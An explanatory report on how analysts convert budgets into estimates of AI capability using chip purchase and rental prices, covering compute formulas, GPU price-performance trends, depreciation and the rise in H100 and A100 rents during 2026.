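# Hardware prices as a measure of small actors' access to capable AI

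## How a budget is converted into an estimate of AI access

Forecasters and policy analysts often use the price of computing hardware as a proxy for access to artificial intelligence. They are usually concerned with small actors, meaning people or groups whose AI budgets are far below a leading laboratory's, such as university groups, start-ups, criminal gangs and hobbyists. Direct evidence about what these actors can do is scarce, while chip prices are comparatively easy to find. Analysts use the proxy to estimate what AI an actor with a given budget could obtain, and when. Dividing the budget by the price of computation gives a rough estimate of what the actor could obtain. The timing depends on how fast the price of computation falls and how fast developers learn to do more with less computation.

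Large AI models run on accelerators, chips built for parallel arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and three generations of Nvidia data-centre chips, the V100, A100 and H100, appear throughout the literature. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a chip performs each second. Compute is the total arithmetic used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date.

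### Four routes to a capability

Hardware prices measure access best when an actor trains a model from scratch, because computation is then the main thing it has to buy. Training from scratch is also by far the most expensive route. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

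An actor can instead fine-tune an existing open-weight model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. The same hardware prices apply, but fine-tuning uses much less compute. Erben and colleagues make an educated guess that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% of the compute of the original training. They also cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems, rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies a model becomes its legal provider under the European Commission's guidelines only if the change is significant. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

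Running a downloaded model costs even less, because someone else has already paid for the training. The actor still needs chips, but the chips' memory can matter more than their speed. At one byte per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least six H100s.

The remaining route is to pay for a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and answers requests over the internet, so the actor needs no accelerator. Hardware prices affect this route only indirectly, through the provider's price, which also depends on its software efficiency and profit margin. The provider can also refuse a customer or block a request, which nobody can do with a model the actor has already downloaded.

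Hardware prices directly affect the cost of training, adapting and running a model, and indirectly affect the price of hosted access. But most published estimates are for training. They apply to an actor who has to build everything alone, so they overstate the money needed for any capability that can already be downloaded or bought, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

### From dollars to capability

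Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the logic of the training route formally. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = f_h(*i*), where f_h stands for the price-performance of hardware, meaning the computing performance that a dollar buys. That budget yields a performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a given performance requires. Put together:

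p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper (the access effect) and a given budget buys higher performance (the performance effect). In practice, an estimate converts dollars to chip time, chip time to compute, compute to model performance on a technical measure, and that performance to real-world capability, with a separate assumption for each conversion. The equation leaves out two of these steps, chip time and real-world capability.

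The analyst assumes that the actor can obtain chips at the quoted price when converting dollars to chip time. This assumption is often doubtful for small buyers, as the prices below illustrate.

Converting chip time into compute requires a figure for utilisation, the share of a chip's peak performance that a real job achieves. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for training language models. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. It is unclear where a small actor would fall in that range. Small jobs avoid the bottlenecks that arise when thousands of chips exchange results, but a small actor is less likely to employ engineers who know how to keep the chips busy.

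Converting compute into performance requires more assumptions than any other step. Pilz and colleagues assume enough training data and equal access to improvements in algorithms, and they note that a large training run also requires talented researchers. Equal access is the weakest of these assumptions. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, so an outsider with the same compute may well get a worse model. Any table that matches compute to performance also goes out of date quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

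The last step is to convert performance into capability. Performance here means a measure such as a language model's error in predicting the next word, while a capability is a task the model can do, such as solving a programming problem. Heim and Pilz distinguish the two in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* because performance improves smoothly with compute, while capabilities can appear abruptly. Erben and colleagues add that the correlation between initial training compute and capability has weakened, since developers now gain a good deal from later training stages and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

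### The rental calculation

For an actor who rents chips by the hour, the arithmetic is short:

compute = (budget ÷ hourly price) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. A reasonable price for an H100 is $2.35 an hour, which SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports for one-year contracts in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. At that price, one dollar buys 1,532 seconds of chip time. The chip's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, so at 40% utilisation a dollar buys about 6 × 10^17 FLOP.

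Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters active at each step and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Based on this rule of thumb, the last column below shows one combination of N and D that each budget would cover.

| Budget | H100-hours | Compute (FLOP) | A model this would train |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 426 | 6 × 10^20 | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
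| $100,000 | 42,600 | 6 × 10^22 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens |
| $10 million | 4.3 million | 6 × 10^24 | 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |

At this rate, the version of AlphaFold that Pilz and colleagues cite, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, would cost about $165 in H100 time to train, since it needed only about 10^20 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $63 million. Compute is not a reliable measure of importance, because a specialised scientific model can be very cheap to train and still matter a great deal.

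The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra obligations on the developer. At 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that much compute costs about $16 million. This is more than any of the three example budgets, though the largest covers 60% of it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Regulators also use the calculation in the other direction. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) include a hardware-based approach to estimating training compute. In the version that Erben and colleagues describe, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of training and the utilisation.

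All these dollar figures depend on the inputs. Raising utilisation from 20% to 60% cuts the cost of 10^25 FLOP from $33 million to $11 million. The hourly chip price matters even more. IntuitionLabs, a commercial site that tracks list prices, found on-demand H100 rates in 2026 ranging from $1.99 an hour, for a slower version of the chip, to $12.29 on Microsoft's Azure. At the Azure rate, 10^25 FLOP costs $86 million.

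The $2.35 rate is also a poor fit for small budgets because it is a contract price. A one-year contract costs about $20,600 for a single H100 and $165,000 for a standard server of eight. An actor with $1,000 can afford neither, and one with $100,000 cannot afford the server. Actors who cannot afford a contract would have to rent on demand, where a typical list price later in the year was $3.99 an hour. At that rate, $1,000 buys 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 40% less than the table shows. This estimate also assumes that a GPU is available, but in March 2026 SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU.

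### Buying instead of renting

An owner spreads the purchase price over the chip's working life:

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s ÷ purchase price) × utilisation × lifetime in seconds

This version of the method comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), in which Ben Cottier converted the training compute of 124 AI systems into dollars, assuming 35% utilisation and a two-year hardware lifetime. Others had made such estimates before, including Ajeya Cotra in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI and the cloud company Lambda for OpenAI's GPT-3, but Cottier worked more systematically, applying one procedure to systems from more than a decade. Analysts of small actors reverse the calculation, starting with a budget and solving for the compute it can buy.

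Estimates of the cost of training GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on V100s, depend heavily on whether the hardware is treated as owned or rented. Cottier spread a V100 price of about $9,030 over two years of continuous use, which gave $0.52 an hour and a hardware cost of $1.1 million. Lambda had used its own rental price of $1.50 an hour and a utilisation of 25%, and got $4.6 million. Cottier thought that the rental-based figures were too high for companies with their own chips, but that estimates like his might be too low. He judged that true costs were about twice his hardware-specific estimates, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 10 times.

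Buyers of hardware also pay for electricity. The cost is the power draw in kilowatts, multiplied by the hours of use and the price per kilowatt-hour, with an allowance for cooling. For GPT-3, Epoch AI estimated this cost at about $167,000, or 15% of the $1.1 million hardware cost. Rental prices already include electricity, maintenance and the provider's profit.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the fixed lifetime with gradual depreciation. In its model, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, and the cost of a training run is the value the chips lose during it. Estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average as these.

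The purchase formula usually overestimates how much compute a small actor can get, because it assumes that the chip runs day and night for years. If the owner uses it one day in five and cannot resell it, each dollar buys a fifth as much compute. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* estimates that owning an H100 becomes cheaper than renting one after 18 to 24 months of continuous heavy use. The owner also has to pay the full price upfront. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the training run's share of that cost, plus energy, was $40 million.

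### Costs outside the formula

Both versions include only the cost of a single successful training run. Developers also spend compute on experiments, failed attempts and evaluation, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that a project's total compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. On that basis, a model at the EU's threshold would need between $20 million and $66 million of rented chip time.

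Staff are the other large cost. Researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including equity. These proportions may not apply to small actors, who sometimes work unpaid, but an actor who lacks the skills has to hire people who have them or proceed without that expertise.

Networking made up another 9% to 13%. The purchase formula leaves this out, and a rental price covers it only if the provider supplies fast links between servers. Without those links, a large group of chips can fall well short of the assumed utilisation. Sid Black, who led the development of the open language model GPT-NeoX-20B, told Epoch AI that communication between chips is the bottleneck in training large language models. The cost of collecting and cleaning data is also missing, and it varies too much between projects for a standard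 percentage to cover it.

An actor with $10 million who spends half of it on compute, and half of that compute on the final run, has $2.5 million for that run. That buys about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the figure in the table.

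## Purchase prices of new chips

Analysts measure how quickly price-performance improves by dividing each chip's peak speed by its price, plotting the results by date and fitting an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), where Y is price-performance and t is the time in years. The annual growth rate is then e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β, so growth of 41% a year means doubling about every two years.

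Published growth rates range from under 20% a year to nearly 60%. Much of the gap comes from decisions researchers make before fitting a curve: which chips to include, which kind of arithmetic to measure, which price to use and how to adjust for inflation.

### Which chips

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) compiled a large early series in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* by merging two existing datasets. It covers 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, many of them ordinary graphics cards. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), growing about 33% a year. Cotra had assumed a very similar doubling time of 2.5 years in her 2020 forecast.

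The doubling time depended on which GPUs were counted. For the 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known machine-learning models, it was 2.07 years, or growth of 40% a year. For the best-value GPU on sale each month, it was 2.95 years, or 26% a year. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu were wary of the 2.07-year figure because AI researchers had used middling GPUs in the early years and some of the best ones later, so part of the trend could come from researchers choosing better GPUs. They recommended using a doubling time of 2.5 years.

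Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, used a much narrower selection of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025, because most firms that use AI depend on these chips. Performance per dollar grew 41% a year with 16-bit numbers and 31% with 32-bit numbers. They contrast their results with those of Baily and colleagues, who studied a mixture of consumer and professional GPUs and found that the price of a unit of computing speed fell by about 24% a year. That fall is equivalent to a rise in performance per dollar of about 32% a year, which is close to the 31% found for 32-bit numbers.

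### Which arithmetic

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second and hold more in memory. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre chips have also had tensor cores, which are circuits designed for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is on average about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Tensor cores and shorter number formats account for about half of the growth in chip performance since their introduction.

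Whether a new chip looks like an improvement can depend on the choice of format. The table below compares the GB300, a 2025 chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with two older Nvidia chips, using published speeds and Epoch AI's price estimates.

| Measure of speed | GB300's performance per dollar relative to the P100 (2016) | Relative to the H100 at its 2025 price |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 1.6 | 0.7 |
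| 16-bit arithmetic, with tensor cores where available | 24 | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI's bit-adjusted measure (explained below) | 37 | 2.3 |

Over nine years, these ratios correspond to growth of about 5%, 42% and 49% a year. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 was better value in 2025 than the newer chip. But almost nobody trains large models that way any more, so the 32-bit row has little relevance to AI.

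The main limitation of Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) is that it uses 32-bit peak speed throughout. The series covers GPUs that developers have used to train models with over a billion parameters, along with GPUs designed for machine learning. Its prices come from Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*, a dataset that records prices at release and fills gaps from news coverage and price archives. Our World in Data notes that modern training usually runs faster than the chart implies, and that the figures leave out electricity, cooling and buildings. The series is useful for tracking a long trend in one consistent unit, but it probably understates recent progress in AI hardware.

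*Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, also used 32-bit speed for its main results. Its 16-bit figures covered only 91 GPUs and showed a doubling time of about 2.3 years, with no significant difference between the formats. A 2019 analysis by Bergal showed a large difference, with growth of 17% a year in 32-bit arithmetic and 47% in a 16-bit format suited to neural networks, but the faster trend was based on nine data points. In a later review of *Trends in GPU price-performance*, one of its two authors wrote that 32-bit speed was the wrong thing to look at in modern machine learning, because it leaves out tensor cores and shorter formats.

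Rankings of individual chips also depend on the number format. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the best value in 32-bit arithmetic. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 did about ten times as many operations per dollar.

Comparing chips across number formats overstates growth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024, or about 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this compares 16-bit speed on the oldest chip with 4-bit speed on the newest. Formats cannot keep shrinking, so that rate is a poor guide to future growth. The 4-bit figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed when half the numbers in the data are zeros. Counting sparsity raises Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit growth rate from 41% to 50%.

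### Which price, in which dollars

Most long price series use the price at release. For gaming cards, this price is published. For data-centre chips, researchers often have to estimate it, because Nvidia typically announces no official retail price and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped roughly a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they could not find reliable prices.

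A chip's reported price also depends on whether it includes the server around the chip. One Epoch AI series divides the launch price of Nvidia's complete eight-GPU server by eight, so it includes the cost of the server and the links between chips. Epoch AI's newest series uses the price of the accelerator alone. The difference can be large, as with the A100. Nvidia's A100 server cost $199,000 at launch in 2020, or about $25,000 per GPU, while a single A100 card cost around $10,000 in 2023.

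The difference between server and card prices affects the trend in performance per dollar as well as its level. A server of H100s cost about $34,000 per GPU in 2023. An H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so at early server prices for both chips, its performance per dollar was 2.3 times the A100's. In Epoch AI's card-based series, the ratio is only 1.3. Part of the gap arises because the A100's price had fallen by the time the H100 arrived. A buyer choosing between the two in 2023 would have paid the A100's price at that time, so the smaller figure better reflects that buyer's choice.

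Adjusting for inflation makes less difference. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series grows 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars and 45% in ordinary dollars. The adjustment raises the prices of older chips, which makes the improvement look faster. Our World in Data also uses US consumer prices because it lacks a price index specific to AI, and reasons that they show what else the money could have bought. The unadjusted rate is more relevant for someone with a fixed budget in dollars.

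### Epoch AI's spending-weighted series

Most of the series above give a rarely bought chip the same weight as a bestseller. Epoch AI's 2026 series instead weights 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon by what buyers spent on each. For every quarter Q from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculates:

performance per dollar (Q) = Σ [TPP_i × units_i(Q)] ÷ Σ [price_i × units_i(Q)]

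Here *i* stands for each type of chip, and *units* is the number sold in the quarter. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. If a chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, both formats give the same TPP, so switching to a shorter format does not count as progress by itself. US export controls on chips use the same measure.

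By this measure, the average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 in late 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which doubles the amount every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, still gives 49% as the current rate.

The table shows four of the chips. The price ranges come from Epoch AI's documentation of its sales estimates.

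| Chip | Price estimate | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–$15,000 | 0.63 in early 2023 |
| H100 | $30,000 in 2023, $26,000 in 2025 | 0.80 in early 2023, 1.00 in late 2025 |
| GB300 | $38,000–$49,000 | 2.33 in late 2025 |
| TPU v6e (Google) | about $4,100, paid by Google | 5.88 in late 2025 |

From early 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year, because most spending went to H100s and their price barely fell. It then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over, and by the last quarter of 2025 the GB200 and GB300 made up 79% of spending. The 49% is therefore an average over one period of slow growth and one change of chip generation. The statistical interval is probably too narrow as a guide to the next few years, because twelve quarters with only one big transition cannot show how often such transitions happen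 or how large they usually are.

The GB300's score also depends on the number format. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, the standalone version of this GPU, is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore much higher in 4-bit arithmetic, and the score of 2.33 is consistent with that format. In 16-bit arithmetic the score would be about 1.5, below the 1.76 of the cheaper GB200, which is equally fast in that format. Refitting the trend to Epoch AI's quarterly table with the GB300 at 1.5 lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. Actors who can use 4-bit arithmetic, mostly for running models, get the full gain, while those who train in 16-bit get the smaller one.

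### The prices small buyers face

Only Google could buy the TPU v6e at the low price in Epoch AI's series. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's at what outside customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Outsiders have mostly had to rent TPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Google Cloud charged $2.70 an hour for a TPU v6e, so 63 days of rent would cover Google's own purchase cost. At that rate, the TPU offers about 1.4 times as much 16-bit peak speed per dollar as an H100 rented at the $3.99 on-demand price quoted earlier, compared with almost six times as much at the prices in the series. In Google's own benchmarks on language models, the TPU's advantage is around four times.

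This problem affects the level of the series much more than its trend. Refitting with only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI's table lists by name gives a trend of 48% a year and lowers the late-2025 average from 2.33 to 2.13 times the H100's. An analyst estimating how fast value improves can mostly ignore the problem, but one converting a budget into compute should leave out the Google and Amazon chips.

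Small buyers also pay more for Nvidia's chips than the prices in the series. GPUs need a server to run in, and one cost breakdown cited by Epoch AI puts the price of an eight-GPU H100 server at about 38% more than the GPUs alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that chip prices do not represent the full capital cost, which also includes buildings, cooling and the equipment that connects servers. Larger buyers also get discounts. Apple, which is a large company but not one of the largest buyers of AI hardware, reportedly paid between $3.7 million and $4 million for each rack of 72 GB300s, or $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU. That is above the top of Epoch AI's range for the GPU, although the rack price includes networking and other parts.

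The most telling evidence for small buyers comes from public price listings that Epoch AI gathered while estimating H100 prices. The listed servers generally cost about $35,000 per GPU, with no clear trend over time, while the estimated average price of the GPU fell from about $30,000 to $26,000. The sample is small, but buyers who have to pay the listed price may have seen little or none of the decline.

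A buyer with $10 million could get about 280 H100s in working servers at $35,000 per GPU, or roughly 385 at the price of the cards alone. The same money would buy two of the GB300 racks at Apple's price. An actor with $100,000 could not afford one new eight-GPU server of either generation, and $1,000 would not buy any chip in the series for which Epoch AI reports a price. Someone with $1,000 would buy a gaming card, which Epoch AI's sales estimates exclude. Gaming cards often look better per dollar than data-centre chips, but they have much slower links to other cards, so they are poorly suited to large training runs.

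The series also cannot show how the price of an existing chip changes as it ages. Every chip except the H100 has a single price for all years, so the A100's score rises from 0.63 to 0.65 during 2023 only because of the inflation adjustment. This is a serious gap for small actors, because they are more likely to use older chips, whose used and rental prices follow supply and demand.

Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of what a buyer gets. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, per dollar, memory capacity grew only about 9% a year and the rate at which chips can read that memory grew about 8%. A job limited by memory will therefore improve far more slowly than the headline rate. The manufacturers' peak figures also assume a clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. But growth in peak speed can also understate growth in useful capacity. An analysis from November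 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, meaning running models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

Data on whole systems provide a check on the chip figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost doubled every year. These rates imply that performance per dollar grew about 26% a year, slower than any recent estimate for AI chips alone. These supercomputers are among the most expensive machines in the world, so the figure may not apply to a single server.

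Across these methods, new hardware has kept giving buyers more computation per dollar for almost two decades, and 30% to 50% a year is a reasonable range for growth in the chips used in AI. At the rental rate used earlier, 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million. If computation per dollar of rent grew as fast as it does for new chips, that cost would fall to $100,000 in about 13 years at 50% a year, or 19 years at 30%.

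## Rental and resale prices of older chips

Rents for older chips rose in 2026, although many analysts expect accelerators to pass from rich buyers to poorer ones because computers usually get cheaper as they age. Bizety's *The Great GPU Cascade* predicted that the millions of H100s sold in 2023 and 2024 would become affordable for start-ups and small businesses. A100s had already started to move to less demanding work. According to *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), an analysis by Barkr, a company that values loan collateral, they trained frontier models in 2021 and 2022, moved to inference over the next two years, and now run batch jobs and other low-priority work. If old chips keep getting cheaper while new ones improve, small actors benefit from both changes.

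### How fast a chip should lose value

The usual accounting method is straight-line depreciation, which assumes that an asset loses the same amount of value every year until it is worth nothing. After *t* years, a chip that cost *P* and has a working life of *L* years has this value:

value = P × (1 − t ÷ L)

IP Carrier (2025) gives the example of $250,000 of H100 hardware with a six-year life, which loses $41,667 a year and is worth $125,000 after three years. The result depends heavily on the assumed life, which cloud companies have lengthened. theCUBE Research shows that Amazon assumed its servers would last three years in 2019 and six in 2024, while Google and Microsoft went from four years to six in 2023. Assuming a longer life spreads the cost over more years, which raises reported profits.

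In late 2025, many people expected chips to lose value faster than this. Blockworks' *Friday charts* reported that Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, had accused Nvidia's customers of inflating their earnings with unrealistic depreciation schedules. Nvidia's chief executive had joked that once Blackwell chips were shipping, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. ARPU cites the joke and notes that in 2025 Amazon cut rental prices for some Nvidia GPUs by as much as 45% and shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported that Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud bills, forecast a sharp decline within a few quarters.

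DSHR's Blog (2025) draws on Paul Butler's analysis of how quickly bitcoin-mining machines lose value. Butler found that straight-line depreciation overstates the value of a machine that is old but still worth running. If AI chips behaved the same way, a three-year-old H100 would be worth well under half its original price.

The H100 has so far lost value more slowly than standard depreciation would predict. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that it had kept nearly 80% of its original value by July 2026, about four years after Nvidia announced it. Straight-line depreciation over six years would have left 33%. The rate in Cottier and colleagues' estimates of training costs, about 28% a year, would have left 27%.

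### H100 and A100 rents since 2024

H100 rents peaked near $8 an hour in early 2024, according to Barkr, and SemiAnalysis gives a low of $1.70 in October 2025. These prices aren't directly comparable, because the $8 is what customers paid for scarce capacity at the height of a shortage and the $1.70 is for a one-year contract. The drop of almost 80% between them is therefore not a reliable measure of how far rents fell. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* allows a fairer comparison.

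| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | $5.78 | – | $2.50–3.10 |
| January–March 2025 | $3.60 | $2.70–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

For one-year contracts, the midpoint of the middle half of H100 rental prices fell from $2.80 per hour in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about 39%. This is close to what the trend in new chips would predict. If performance per dollar grows by 30% to 50% a year and rents for existing chips fall to match, a $2.80 contract should have cost between $1.40 and $1.80 by October 2025. The same calculation gives $1.15 to $1.60 for April 2026, but the middle half of actual prices was well above that, at $2.10 to $2.70.

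Figures from later in the year come from other compilers, so they are better evidence of the direction of prices than of their level. Digital Citizen's *nvidia a100 h100 and b200 rental prices rise* reported that the hourly price of an H100 rose from just under $2 in January towards $3 by August. In mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, 4.6% more than 30 days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $19 million, up from $16 million at the March contract price. Joan Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon raised the price of its Capacity Blocks, which are advance reservations of GPUs, from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October.

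On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate (Observer, *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, 2026). "Up to twice" describes only the largest increases, and Nvidia benefits when customers believe its chips hold their value. In March, SemiAnalysis had found some H100 customers renewing at exactly the rate they had signed two or three years before, which was itself surprising given how much better new chips had become.

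A100 rents rose too, though probably by much less. On 23 October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published charts based on data from Ornn, which compiles a GPU rental index. Press reports differ on how much each chip's rent increased. A Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), reported rises since January of 143% for the H200 (a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100), 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100. Asianet Newsable reported rises of 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100.

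Sternstein (2026) wrote in the original post, *Charts of the Week*, that rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been under six-year straight-line depreciation. The Russian article wrongly gave these figures as the rise since January, so Asianet Newsable's figures are the right ones for the year to date. For the A100, Sternstein says only that it cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

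The surplus is a weak measure for the A100. Nvidia launched the chip in 2020, so a six-year line from that date would have reached zero by October 2026. Sternstein's line must therefore start from a later price, and a different starting date would give a different surplus. He also points out that A100 and H100 rents had been below the line for longer than they had been above it, and that prices only began to rise sharply in April.

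### Why rents rose

Demand for inference grew very quickly. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models, processed about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion a week in late September 2026, according to Walker's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*. In February 2026, software agents, which call a model many times to finish one task, overtook people as the main source of those tokens. Agents' use then grew 14-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for people, according to Inc. Russia. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and much of its growth may come from customers switching to it.

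More than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter are cached, meaning the model has already processed them and keeps the results for the next step. Reusing them takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory. This may be one reason older chips stayed in demand, since they lag behind new ones much more in speed than in memory.

Memory was running short. In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types were on course to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. By July, the price of DRAM, the working memory in most computers, had risen tenfold in a year, according to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*. Server manufacturers raised their prices by much more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters whose chips would have competed with old H100s. Barkr reports that shortages of grid capacity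 and of components other than GPUs have also delayed about half of the data centres planned for 2026.

AI laboratories also renewed the leases on their H100 and H200 clusters while adding Blackwell clusters. Most observers had expected H100 rents to drop as Blackwell chips arrived, because Blackwell computes much more cheaply, but few old chips came back to the market for contracts of under four years, where smaller companies do most of their renting. According to SemiAnalysis, H100s are still the best value for some training jobs, so the laboratories had good reason to keep them.

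The shortage affected buyers of hardware as well as renters. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025. The New Indian Express reports that Nvidia's US store later listed it at $13,250, and by August 2026 the price was $16,000. The card was no faster, so its performance per dollar fell 46% in 17 months. An actor with $100,000 could have bought eleven at the launch price but only six in August, not counting the computers to put them in. Big technology companies can protect themselves from such increases with long-term supply agreements, but small ones have less bargaining power.

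### What the indexes measure

GPU prices include rental prices for spot, on-demand and contract capacity, and resale prices for the chips themselves. Spot capacity is cheap because the provider can take it back at short notice. On-demand capacity costs more, and the customer pays by the hour with no commitment. Contracts run for months or years at a negotiated price, which neither side usually publishes.

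On-demand prices are easy to collect but respond slowly to a shortage. Providers tend to leave posted prices unchanged for long periods, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price changes. H100 prices slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026 in SemiAnalysis's composite index, which combines posted prices with contract surveys and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. Over the same months, one-year contract prices rose by 38%.

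Advertised prices also differ from what customers pay. Completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in October, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly because they come from different samples and periods. The index of completed rentals also gives more weight to providers' larger rentals, so a small actor would probably pay closer to the advertised rate. At that rate, $1,000 buys about 280 hours on an H100, compared with 365 at the average for completed rentals.

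Most of the companies that publish these figures also have a stake in the market.

| Compiler | What it measures | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Contract prices, from a monthly survey of over 100 market participants | Sells detailed data and arranges some rentals itself |
| Ornn | Completed rentals | Sells futures and protection against falls in chip values |
| Barkr | Resale prices | Sells valuations to lenders who accept GPUs as collateral |

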